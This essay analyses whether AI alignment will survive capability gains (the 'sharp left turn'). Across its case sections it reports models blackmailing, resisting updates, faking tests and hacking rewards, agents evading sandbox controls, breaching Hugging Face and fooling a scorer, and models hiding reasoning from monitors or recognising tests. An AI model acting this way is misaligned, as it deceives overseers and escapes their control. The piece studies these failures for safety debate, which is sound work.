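Barnett and his colleagues object in general to explaining good behaviour by a hidden motive without specific evidence for one. If a coworker brings home-made cookies to the office, they argue, nobody should take seriously the idea that it is a plot to poison everyone unless there is specific evidence of a plot. The comparison leaves out that people trust coworkers because they know from long experience that poisoners are very rare. There is no such experience of highly capable AI systems, and nobody trained the coworker over and over to seem generous. Still, Barnett and his colleagues are right that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence for one. Someone who starts with a high probability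 of hidden motives needs a reason for it other than the good behaviour they are explaining away.

### Six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing models. Their supplement lists six cases:

1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, resorted to blackmail, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malicious software.
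2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models, from several companies, showed or acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it and then cheated again.
4. The chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
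5. ChatGPT flattered its users to an extreme degree after an update.
6. Language models drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of chatbot behaviour that they say one should expect if AIs have strange drives that usually happen to coincide with being helpful. Barnett and his colleagues answer that every case is typically human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that a theory of human drives fits the cases better, and that the behaviour is as rare in chatbots as in people. They argue that if creating superintelligent humans would be acceptable, creating superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans should be too.

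The six cases don't decide between the two theories. A network that learned to write from human text will probably express almost any drive in human terms, so threats and flattery are likely under either theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give better examples of strange behavior elsewhere on the page. Language models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish, and a Claude model playing Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to protect them. They also mention jailbreaks, which are odd inputs that make a model ignore its rules. Barnett and his colleagues see no reason to expect that anyone will design inputs to make a superintelligence misbehave, though people have done this to every popular chatbot so far.

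Neither reading helps much with the sharp left turn, which is about whether a system keeps doing what its developers intend. Anthropic didn't intend Claude to blackmail anyone, whether the impulse was alien or human. Human drives also don't guarantee that a system far more powerful than any human would be safe. People restrain one another partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

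### Does misbehaviour count for more than good behaviour?

Yudkowsky and Soares give this list on the same page as their warning that lessons from language models may not transfer, but anyone who discounts good behaviour in today's models for that reason must discount misbehaviour too. Part of the conflict disappears if they mean the list only as an answer to people who think AI is already easy to make nice, because a counterexample from a present model refutes a claim about present models whether or not any lesson transfers. But they also write that to learn what a mind will pursue once it has matured, one has to look at how it behaves in strange and high-pressure conditions. That advice is useful only if something carries over from the immature system to the mature one.

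Proponents of the claim could reply that companies repeatedly train their models to seem friendly, so even a model with bad goals would usually seem friendly. Misbehaviour appears in spite of that training, so it may be stronger evidence than good behaviour.

Suppose that a present model's alignment is either robust or brittle, where "brittle" means that it holds only under ordinary conditions. In a certain kind of test, a robust model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time and a brittle one 10 per cent. Both rates are low because training has taught both models to behave well. One bad result multiplies the odds that the model is brittle by 0.10 / 0.01, or 10. One good result multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who starts at 50 per cent goes up to 91 per cent after a bad result but only down to 48 after a good one. So the defence is right that a bad result counts for much more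 than a good one. But about 24 independent good results cancel one bad result, so good behaviour must count for something. Mowshowitz grants that the survival of alignment techniques so far is "not zero evidence", because the opposite result had been possible and would have been bad news.

The list also omits how many tests or conversations it came from. In a thousand tests, the robust model would misbehave about ten times and the brittle one about a hundred. Either would supply six alarming stories, so only the rate distinguishes them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that typical conversations are the wrong place to look, and that edge cases reveal what a model is really like. That may be so, but if failing an edge-case test is stronger evidence that a model is brittle, passing one is also stronger evidence that it is robust. If a brittle model would fail half the time under pressure,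 each test passed under pressure nearly halves the odds that the model is brittle, provided it doesn't realise that it is in a test.

All this concerns today's models. It is evidence about a sharp left turn only if lessons from these models transfer to later ones. Suppose that if lessons transfer, the probability of a turn is 0.8 if today's models are brittle and 0.2 if they are robust. If lessons don't transfer, the probability is 0.5 either way. The table shows the probability of a turn after a single result, starting from 0.5.

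| Chance that lessons transfer | After one bad result | After one good result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.5% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Doubt about transfer weakens good and bad results in the same proportion. Someone who gives transfer an even chance can still be much more worried by one blackmail attempt than reassured by one polite conversation. Someone who accepts the strongest form of the unsampled-mechanism objection is in the bottom row, where the blackmail attempt provides no evidence either.

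Some evidence could still apply after a change of mechanism because it concerns the developers. Mowshowitz replies to the landmine hubcaps story that if major car companies really did such a thing, people would have learned something important about whether to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. Likewise, releasing a model that cheats or feeds delusions is evidence about a company's care and competence, and the same companies may well build the first autonomous learners. But successes have to count here too. Barnett and his colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them in later versions.

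### What would count against the critics?

Pope takes the clearest position of the critics here. He would be wrong about present techniques if a routine advance made one of them useless and ordinary engineering couldn't restore it. He is less clear about AIs that refine their own training data. He calls the risks manageable but doesn't say how much drift from human values would be too much.

Barnett and his colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making no clear predictions, but they never say in their own essay what would change their minds. This is a problem for their theory that AIs have human drives, which can explain a kind chatbot and "MechaHitler" equally well because humans have been both generous and murderous. To test the theory, they would have to say in advance which behaviour would be too strange to count as human. They could start by judging the Minecraft case, or the suggestion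 in the supplement that a chatbot might be pursuing a particular upbeat rhythm in its users' replies.

Evidence could count against two of their other claims. They say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating for reward. A serious failure with no milder version in earlier models would count against that. They also say that developers can make AI safer by fixing problems from one version to the next, and here the evidence is already mixed. Anthropic reported that the final Claude Opus 4 rarely took extreme actions such as blackmail and that testers found them hard to provoke, but also that such actions were more common than in its earlier models. On this measure, a newer model was less aligned than its predecessors even after its developers had worked on the problem. Barnett and his colleagues could reasonably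 call that a temporary setback. They could make their view testable by saying how many generations in a row such an increase would have to last before they no longer considered it temporary.

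## Have new ways of building AI already put the claim to the test?

Since about 2022, AI developers have changed how they improve their models at least three times. They trained language models on people's ratings, then rewarded them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and then had them work for hours or days as agents that use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026 they also began giving the models some AI research to do. Each change is a natural test of the sharp left turn because it turned an unsampled mechanism into a sampled one and let people see whether alignment carried over.

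### What would count as a failure

New models always have faults, so a fault alone is no evidence for the claim. The claim predicts that methods which worked before a change will fail after it, and that developers won't be able to repair them readily. A result supports it if three conditions hold:

1. A method kept some kind of misbehaviour rare in models built the old way.
2. The same method no longer does so in models built the new way.
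3. Developers know about the problem and have worked on it, but the next generation of models misbehaves at least as often, unless they give up the new capability.

Requiring one further generation is a judgement call, and a stricter reader could require two, as long as they choose before seeing the results.

The third condition is meant to exclude ordinary bugs, such as one in the GPT-5 series. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (The Deep Feed, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the cause, a reward meant to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality. The reward had scored answers with creature metaphors above equivalent answers without them, and the habit had leaked into other training data. The habit lasted through several versions, but it came from a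 reward signal that OpenAI could change.

Software that blocks a model's harmful actions doesn't count as a repair here, because it contains the model without aligning it.

### Training on human ratings

The first change was an alignment method. Developers collected people's ratings of a model's answers and trained the model to give answers that would be rated highly. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training made models much more useful without adding much to what they could do in principle, so it was a mild test of the claim. Alignment improved on most measures, although people can also rate flattering answers highly.

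Optimists have since argued that, if pessimistic theories were right, such training, and later versions in which an AI does the rating, should have gone badly. Soares's forecast that alignment measures would improve before the turn fits the good result equally well, but he made it after this training had begun. The episode is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### Rewards for solving problems

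From late 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them when the answer was right or the code passed its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. That length was about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, before this change. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a hundred times longer. Other improvements contributed, so not all of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

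METR doesn't consider the 11.3 hours reliable and couldn't tell how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR got 11.3 hours by counting each cheating attempt as a failure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

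METR notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But R&D World reported that OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own account of the model.

Both sides of the debate had expected more of this kind of failure, which researchers call reward hacking. A decade earlier, OpenAI had described a game-playing program that learned to circle round collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. The first two conditions probably hold, since instructions and human ratings had kept such elaborate cheating rare in earlier models, though those models were also less capable of it.

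The third condition is doubtful. In late 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, compared how often leading models hacked their rewards in 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four companies use reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine the rate. Within about six months, OpenAI went from the highest cheating rate METR had seen to the lowest in Gray Swan's comparison. The two organisations used different tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the change looks more like a successful repair than evidence that a method had stopped working for good.

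### Agents that run for days

The most detailed evidence about long-running agents comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. The main one was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, for most purposes, away from one another. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes how the agents got round its controls and broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

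OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, even though agents had noted in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

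The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked.

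In its technical report, OpenAI found that agents with more computing time to reason were more likely to join the board. This would be expected if alignment weakens as a system works longer on its own, but also if the agents' alignment never changed, because an agent that works longer has more chances to find the board.

OpenAI blames ordinary training. During the runs that contributed to the research model, agents sometimes earned rewards after getting round restrictions, and they probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have had, rose sharply. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their instructions.

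After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during such evaluations. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut that tendency by a factor of more than 100. This counts against condition 2, because a familiar method still worked when OpenAI applied it. The result is weaker evidence than one from the original episode would be, because OpenAI designed the test afterwards and knew what to look for.

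In one respect, the incident resembles what Soares described. The group reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Agents divided up the work, shared discoveries, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The group gained ability through shared notes and cooperation, outside gradient descent, as Soares expected of many future gains. But his argument that repair will be hard is about misbehaviour that also arises outside training. Here training had already encouraged the probing and the improvised communication, so developers could hope to train them out.

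One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that the attack had surprised her, and called it a major warning shot. It still had milder precedents, as Barnett and his colleagues would predict, but the people who saw them didn't heed the warning. In May, agents in training had left notes for one another in the same internal software service, and an internal team noticed some of this. In late June, the staff on call traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

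### Did the repairs hold?

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security, monitoring and alignment training. It planned to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents, and staying within their permissions on long tasks. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. According to Transformer, OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI also reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer stretches of work.

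Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were less encouraging. Forkast reported that in simulated environments Astra had written malicious code, created fake identities and slipped malware into shared software. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

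The fourfold rise after a serious incident resembles condition 3 but doesn't establish it, because the figure counts completed attacks and so mixes how often a model tried with how often it succeeded. If both models tried in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, the results would be the same with no change in alignment. The pre-release version may also have lacked some of the repairs.

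According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that the company's tests could still catch a fault and that it would delay a product because of one, but also that the problem from July remained two months later.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews OpenAI's published safety assessment of it. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It had also become easier to jailbreak during development, which OpenAI partly corrected. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow with each generation, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind. An optimist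 could reply that similar scores from a more capable model show that alignment is keeping pace. Mowshowitz and the optimist disagree about how hard the tests should be, but neither reading shows methods breaking down.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, comes closest of any safeguard to meeting all three conditions. OpenAI hadn't switched its monitors on for the July tests, but it later found that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing a model's tests and risks, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading this monitoring in some tests, and Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the problem. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, the safety organisation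 where Greenblatt is chief scientist, warned that the monitoring could fail completely if developers expand the part of a model's reasoning that takes place inside the network and never appears as text.

Reading a model's reasoning to check its alignment worked on one generation but has worked less well on the next two, possibly because of a change in how the models reason. That is close to what the claim predicts, although this method only checks a model's alignment and doesn't align it. Forkast also notes that monitors that look only at a model's actions do better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers still have some means of checking.

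Reports from inside the companies are more alarming but harder to assess. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six cases from the previous six months. The cases included models trying to evade oversight, inventing data and uploading files without the user's consent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, quotes the company as saying that the industry hasn't solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

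In November the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said some of the models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays their claim that the models had been difficult and at times impossible to control. If that is accurate, condition 3 may already hold inside the companies. But the sources gave no rates to compare with earlier models, and nobody outside the companies can check whether developers later fixed the faults.

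### AI systems that do AI research

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale. The tests included finding out why real research experiments had failed and shortening the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz calls the gain on the second task a huge jump. Five months earlier, METR had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

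This is not yet much of a test, because a model that can do AI research didn't necessarily gain its own ability from research done by AI. Testing the mechanism requires measuring the alignment of a model whose ability came partly from earlier models' work. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating and alignment scores don't show how much of its ability came from earlier models' research.

OpenAI has described how this mechanism could do damage. A model that helps with research might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and still weaken the safety measures of later models. This makes condition 3 more likely than it was after earlier changes, because a misaligned model could be helping to design the repairs.

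### When a model recognises the test

Almost all the reassuring results share a weakness. An alignment test is useful only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and recent models often write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that training had greatly reduced hidden misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. But the trained models also recognised tests more often and behaved better when they did, so recognition may explain part of the improvement.

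The problem has grown since then. Apollo found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised the test in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer reported. OpenAI found even more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison.

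Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 41.1 per cent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of about 2.9 per cent. They can correct for this by counting only the tests it didn't recognise, but the correction fails if the model recognises some tests without writing that it has, as Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already does.

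Models that recognise a test don't always behave well. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were in an evaluation, and they misbehaved because of what they thought the scorer would check. Recognising a test therefore mostly makes good results harder to trust. A model that behaves well may be aligned or may only be behaving for the test, but cheating when it knows researchers may be watching is clear evidence of a fault.

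In June, METR said it was partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because developers who can see cheating would probably also notice something worse. It said a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, since that model might have learned to evade detection. At first sight, this makes the theory of hidden misalignment impossible to disprove, because good behaviour counts as evidence for it.

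The reasoning is sound, however. Suppose that before the next model arrives there is a 40 per cent chance that developers have repaired the fault, a 10 per cent chance that the model hides it, and a 50 per cent chance that it still misbehaves openly. A low rate of misbehaviour rules out the third possibility, so the chance of a repair rises to 80 per cent and the chance of hiding to 20. METR is therefore right to worry more about hiding, though an optimist is also right to think a repair more likely. But the ratio of repair to hiding stays at 4 to 1, as it did for the hidden turn in the residual probability calculation, and more tests of the same kind won't change it. METR thinks that distinguishing the two takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers don't usually get before a release.

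### Grading Ruthenis's predictions

Ruthenis's 2023 predictions cover only language models with the same training setup, so any verdict on the predictions depends on whether later models trained by reinforcement learning to reason and act still count.

| Prediction | If models trained by reinforcement learning count | If they don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Language models won't become agents (2023) | Wrong | Untested |
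| They won't plot against their developers (2023) | Mostly wrong, though the plotting was in readable text and aimed at an automatic scorer | Untested |
| They won't invent whole new fields (2023) | Not yet refuted | Untested |
| No method known in early 2025 is enough for AGI (2025) | Not yet refuted | Covers these models anyway |

The second reading of the 2023 predictions is fairer to what he wrote. Rewarding a model for solving problems is a different kind of training from teaching it to predict text. On this reading, the predictions remain untested, because developers moved to new methods before anyone used the old one to build a model a thousand times larger.

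On this reading, reinforcement learning seems to have gradually removed some of the single limit that, in Ruthenis's view, held back both ability and danger. By 2026 agents could plan and cooperate over several days, and they were dangerous enough to break into another company. But they didn't scheme consistently. They got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and they wrote their intentions where investigators could read them. Ability and danger rose together, as he expected, but they rose gradually, which counts against the idea of a single sharp limit.

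The agents that Greenblatt helped investigate came closer to his scenario, in which capable systems plan in readable text. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less readable, which moves away from that scenario.

In November 2026 Mowshowitz mentioned that someone had used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he hadn't yet examined it. If the proof is right, it shows that a present-day model can contribute to very difficult new mathematics. That would meet only part of the test Ruthenis set for changing his mind, since one proof isn't routine work in most fields. The test also requires that the AIs stay as safe as the language models of 2023, which looks harder to satisfy after the record of 2026.

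His broader claim of 2025 has no deadline, although each gain from reasoning models and agents makes it less likely.

### What Laplace's rule would infer

Suppose someone accepts that alignment has survived all three completed changes of mechanism: ratings, rewards for solving problems, and long-running agents. That is a generous reading of the third. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, turns such a record into a forecast. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at

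(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If alignment has survived all three changes so far, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/5 chance that it will survive the next. The rule assumes that every change has the same unknown chance θ of leaving alignment intact, and that every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. The chance is then the integral of θ⁴ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of θ³, or (1/5) / (1/4) = 4/5.

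However, one failure is enough for a sharp left turn. By Laplace's rule, the chance that alignment survives all of the next k changes is 4 / (4 + k). An optimist who relies on this rule must therefore accept an even chance that at least one of the next four changes will break alignment.

The forecast also depends on how people count changes and survivals. If the Hugging Face incident means alignment failed to survive the change to long-running agents, alignment has survived two changes out of three, and its chance of surviving the next is 3/5. If each of the eleven advances Pope lists counts as a separate survival, the chance is 12/13.

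The estimate also depends on the starting point. Laplace's rule works as if people had already seen one survival and one failure before the record began. A pessimist might start as if there had been one survival and four failures, which gives the first change a 1 in 5 chance of leaving alignment intact. After three survivals, the pessimist should give the next change a (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) chance, or one half.

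Defenders of the claim mostly object that the cases aren't alike. Laplace's rule treats the changes as interchangeable, as if any of them could have come first, but defenders think the danger begins above some level of capability and that every change so far has happened below it. If a rope holds 10, 20 and 30 kilograms, that is some evidence that it will hold 40 but very little evidence that it will hold 400. Defenders can add that developers produced all three gains largely through gradient descent, while the mechanism defenders fear would work outside it.

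Critics can reply that each change looked different beforehand. Reinforcement learning on long tasks was also once an unsampled mechanism. Defenders therefore need to say now which future change would be similar enough to count. If the past changes are too different to count, the Hugging Face incident can't count as a failure either.

Someone could also think the cases are partly alike, and give each past change a tenth of the weight of a truly similar case. Three survivals then count as 0.3 of one, and the rule gives (0.3 + 1) / (0.3 + 2), or about 0.57, up from 0.5 before any of the changes. The record of the past few years should make that person slightly more optimistic about the next change.

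## Can the decisive case be studied without building it?

The kind of system that worries defenders of the sharp left turn claim may be too dangerous to build, but a safer test may prove little. Suppose researchers let a modest system learn on its own for a week on a sealed computer, and it behaves well. A defender can answer that it learned too little or never became capable enough for the turn to happen.

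### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares describe this danger as a gap between "before" and "after", in a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it, "on the first try".

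The gap is about the consequences of a failure, while the sharp left turn is about whether alignment fails as capability grows. Someone could reject the sharp left turn claim and still think that mistakes with AI will one day become irreversible.

Barnett and his colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that could take over the world and AIs that couldn't. They compare AI to genetic engineering that makes people slightly smarter in each generation. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but they would first pass through many intermediate stages in which others could notice problems and adjust. Microsoft is already at such a stage, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily take over the world. Barnett and his colleagues expect AI systems to spend time there too. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a similar point about slow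 progress with a story about people who enslave young dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and his colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

The point behind the dragon story holds, though the story is a poor argument for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. If AI systems ever gain that ability, there will be a first time, however gradually it comes. With gradual progress, the last system without the advantage and the first system with it could have almost the same skills, differing mainly in whether an attempt to take over would succeed. So the intermediate stages that Barnett and his colleagues describe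 give people many chances to correct faults that appear whether or not a takeover would succeed, but far fewer chances to correct a fault that appears only when a takeover would succeed.

People could get only one critical try and still learn something before it. Paul Christiano makes this distinction in a passage quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He rejects the claim that people can't learn anything beforehand, because he expects experiments to give a lot of feedback about what works. The same post quotes the reply that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well.

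Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the second claim. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he isn't claiming any of the difficulties would be impossible for human scientists to solve with a century and unlimited retries. His example is the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals badly through many layers. Most neural networks used it for decades before researchers found and adopted the ReLU, which is much simpler and works far better. He fears that developers will be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids on the critical try.

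He has also predicted how the earlier tries will go. If developers train an AI not to plot against them on simple tasks, he expects it to plot again on sufficiently complex ones, while people can still see it happening. He expects developers to try one fix after another until one seems to hold on the harder tasks, and he expects that fix to fail when it matters. Researchers can test the first prediction on weak systems. The second is an example of a familiar statistical problem. If developers try 20 fixes that don't work, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the hardest visible test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

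Developers have more reason to trust a fix that passes a test when real fixes are common. If a test passes every real fix and 5 per cent of false ones, and one attempt in ten produces a real fix, then about 69 per cent of the fixes that pass are real. If only one attempt in a thousand produces a real fix, the figure is about 2 per cent. Adding a second test with the same error rate, but independent errors, raises the first figure to about 98 per cent and the second to about 29 per cent. Repeated correction can therefore work even when real fixes are rare, as long as the tests pass false fixes for different reasons. That condition could fail if the model recognises tests, because it could then pass them all for the same reason.

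Some developers plan to rely on correction. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would let developers catch and fix a misaligned early AGI even if they haven't solved alignment in general. This is reasonable for systems that people can still correct, but it depends on knowing when they no longer can.

Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer settings similar enough to the dangerous one. He thinks the fear about AI is largely that no such setting exists.

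### Could a theoretical model replace the experiment?

One way to avoid a dangerous experiment is to reason about a simplified model of it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. They argue that nobody should test it directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk.

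They illustrate their method with a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. An accurate simulation might need mathematics that neither of them knows. They can check Bob's argument with a simpler model, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the length of the journey. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this, however precise it is otherwise. A model that includes all three could still be useless if, for example, it left out the width of the Moon.

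Kovarik and his colleagues then do the same for an argument about extinction. People will specify their values imperfectly, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reasons to take the world apart for resources. Taken to the extreme, this would kill everyone, and restrictions on the AI would fail if it were powerful enough. They picture a robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something that nobody had foreseen. A model that could test this argument must meet five conditions:

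1. Its designers have at least tried to make it reasonably accurate.
2. The things people care about aren't built in as basic parts. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" shows nothing.
3. The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything. The virtual meeting software Gather Town fails here, because most of its objects are inert.
4. Some outcome in the model represents human extinction.
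5. The AI has at least one way round its restrictions, such as other agents it can influence or the ability to copy itself.

For a rigorous proof, an outstanding team of experts would also have to find the AI's best strategies and show that they are the best. Experts can do this for some kinds of poker but not for the real world. Each of the five conditions makes the model more complicated and the proof harder. Kovarik and his colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

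This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Engineers rely on many simulations that nobody can solve exactly, and Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model could be useful for experiments even if no one could prove anything about it. They suggest that researchers might be able to split the question into smaller ones and answer those with simpler models.

The sharp left turn is a good candidate for this because it is a claim about alignment, so a model of it needn't include extinction. By the same method, the model would need a learner that gains abilities well beyond those it practised, through a process other than the one that shaped its goals. The goals would also have to be learned. If a programmer writes the goal as a fixed line of code, alignment will survive any amount of learning in the model, because nothing in the model can change the goal. These conditions are demanding, but a laboratory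 could meet them with a small system. The model couldn't show whether a large system would behave the same way.

### When physicists couldn't simply try it

Physicists have faced similar problems. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some worried that an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making its nitrogen fuse. They did calculations at the time, and in 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report.

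Burning spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses. The gain comes from nitrogen nuclei reacting with each other, and the main loss comes from fast electrons, which radiate their energy away through the transparent air. The loss rate followed from known physics, but nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives a target area of 2 barns (a unit of area used in nuclear physics). Measurements of other particles striking nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that each reaction releases the maximum possible energy.

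Even so, the physicists concluded in the report's summary that "the energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They were uneasy that the margin became thin at extreme temperatures, but thought no bomb then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. They allowed a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

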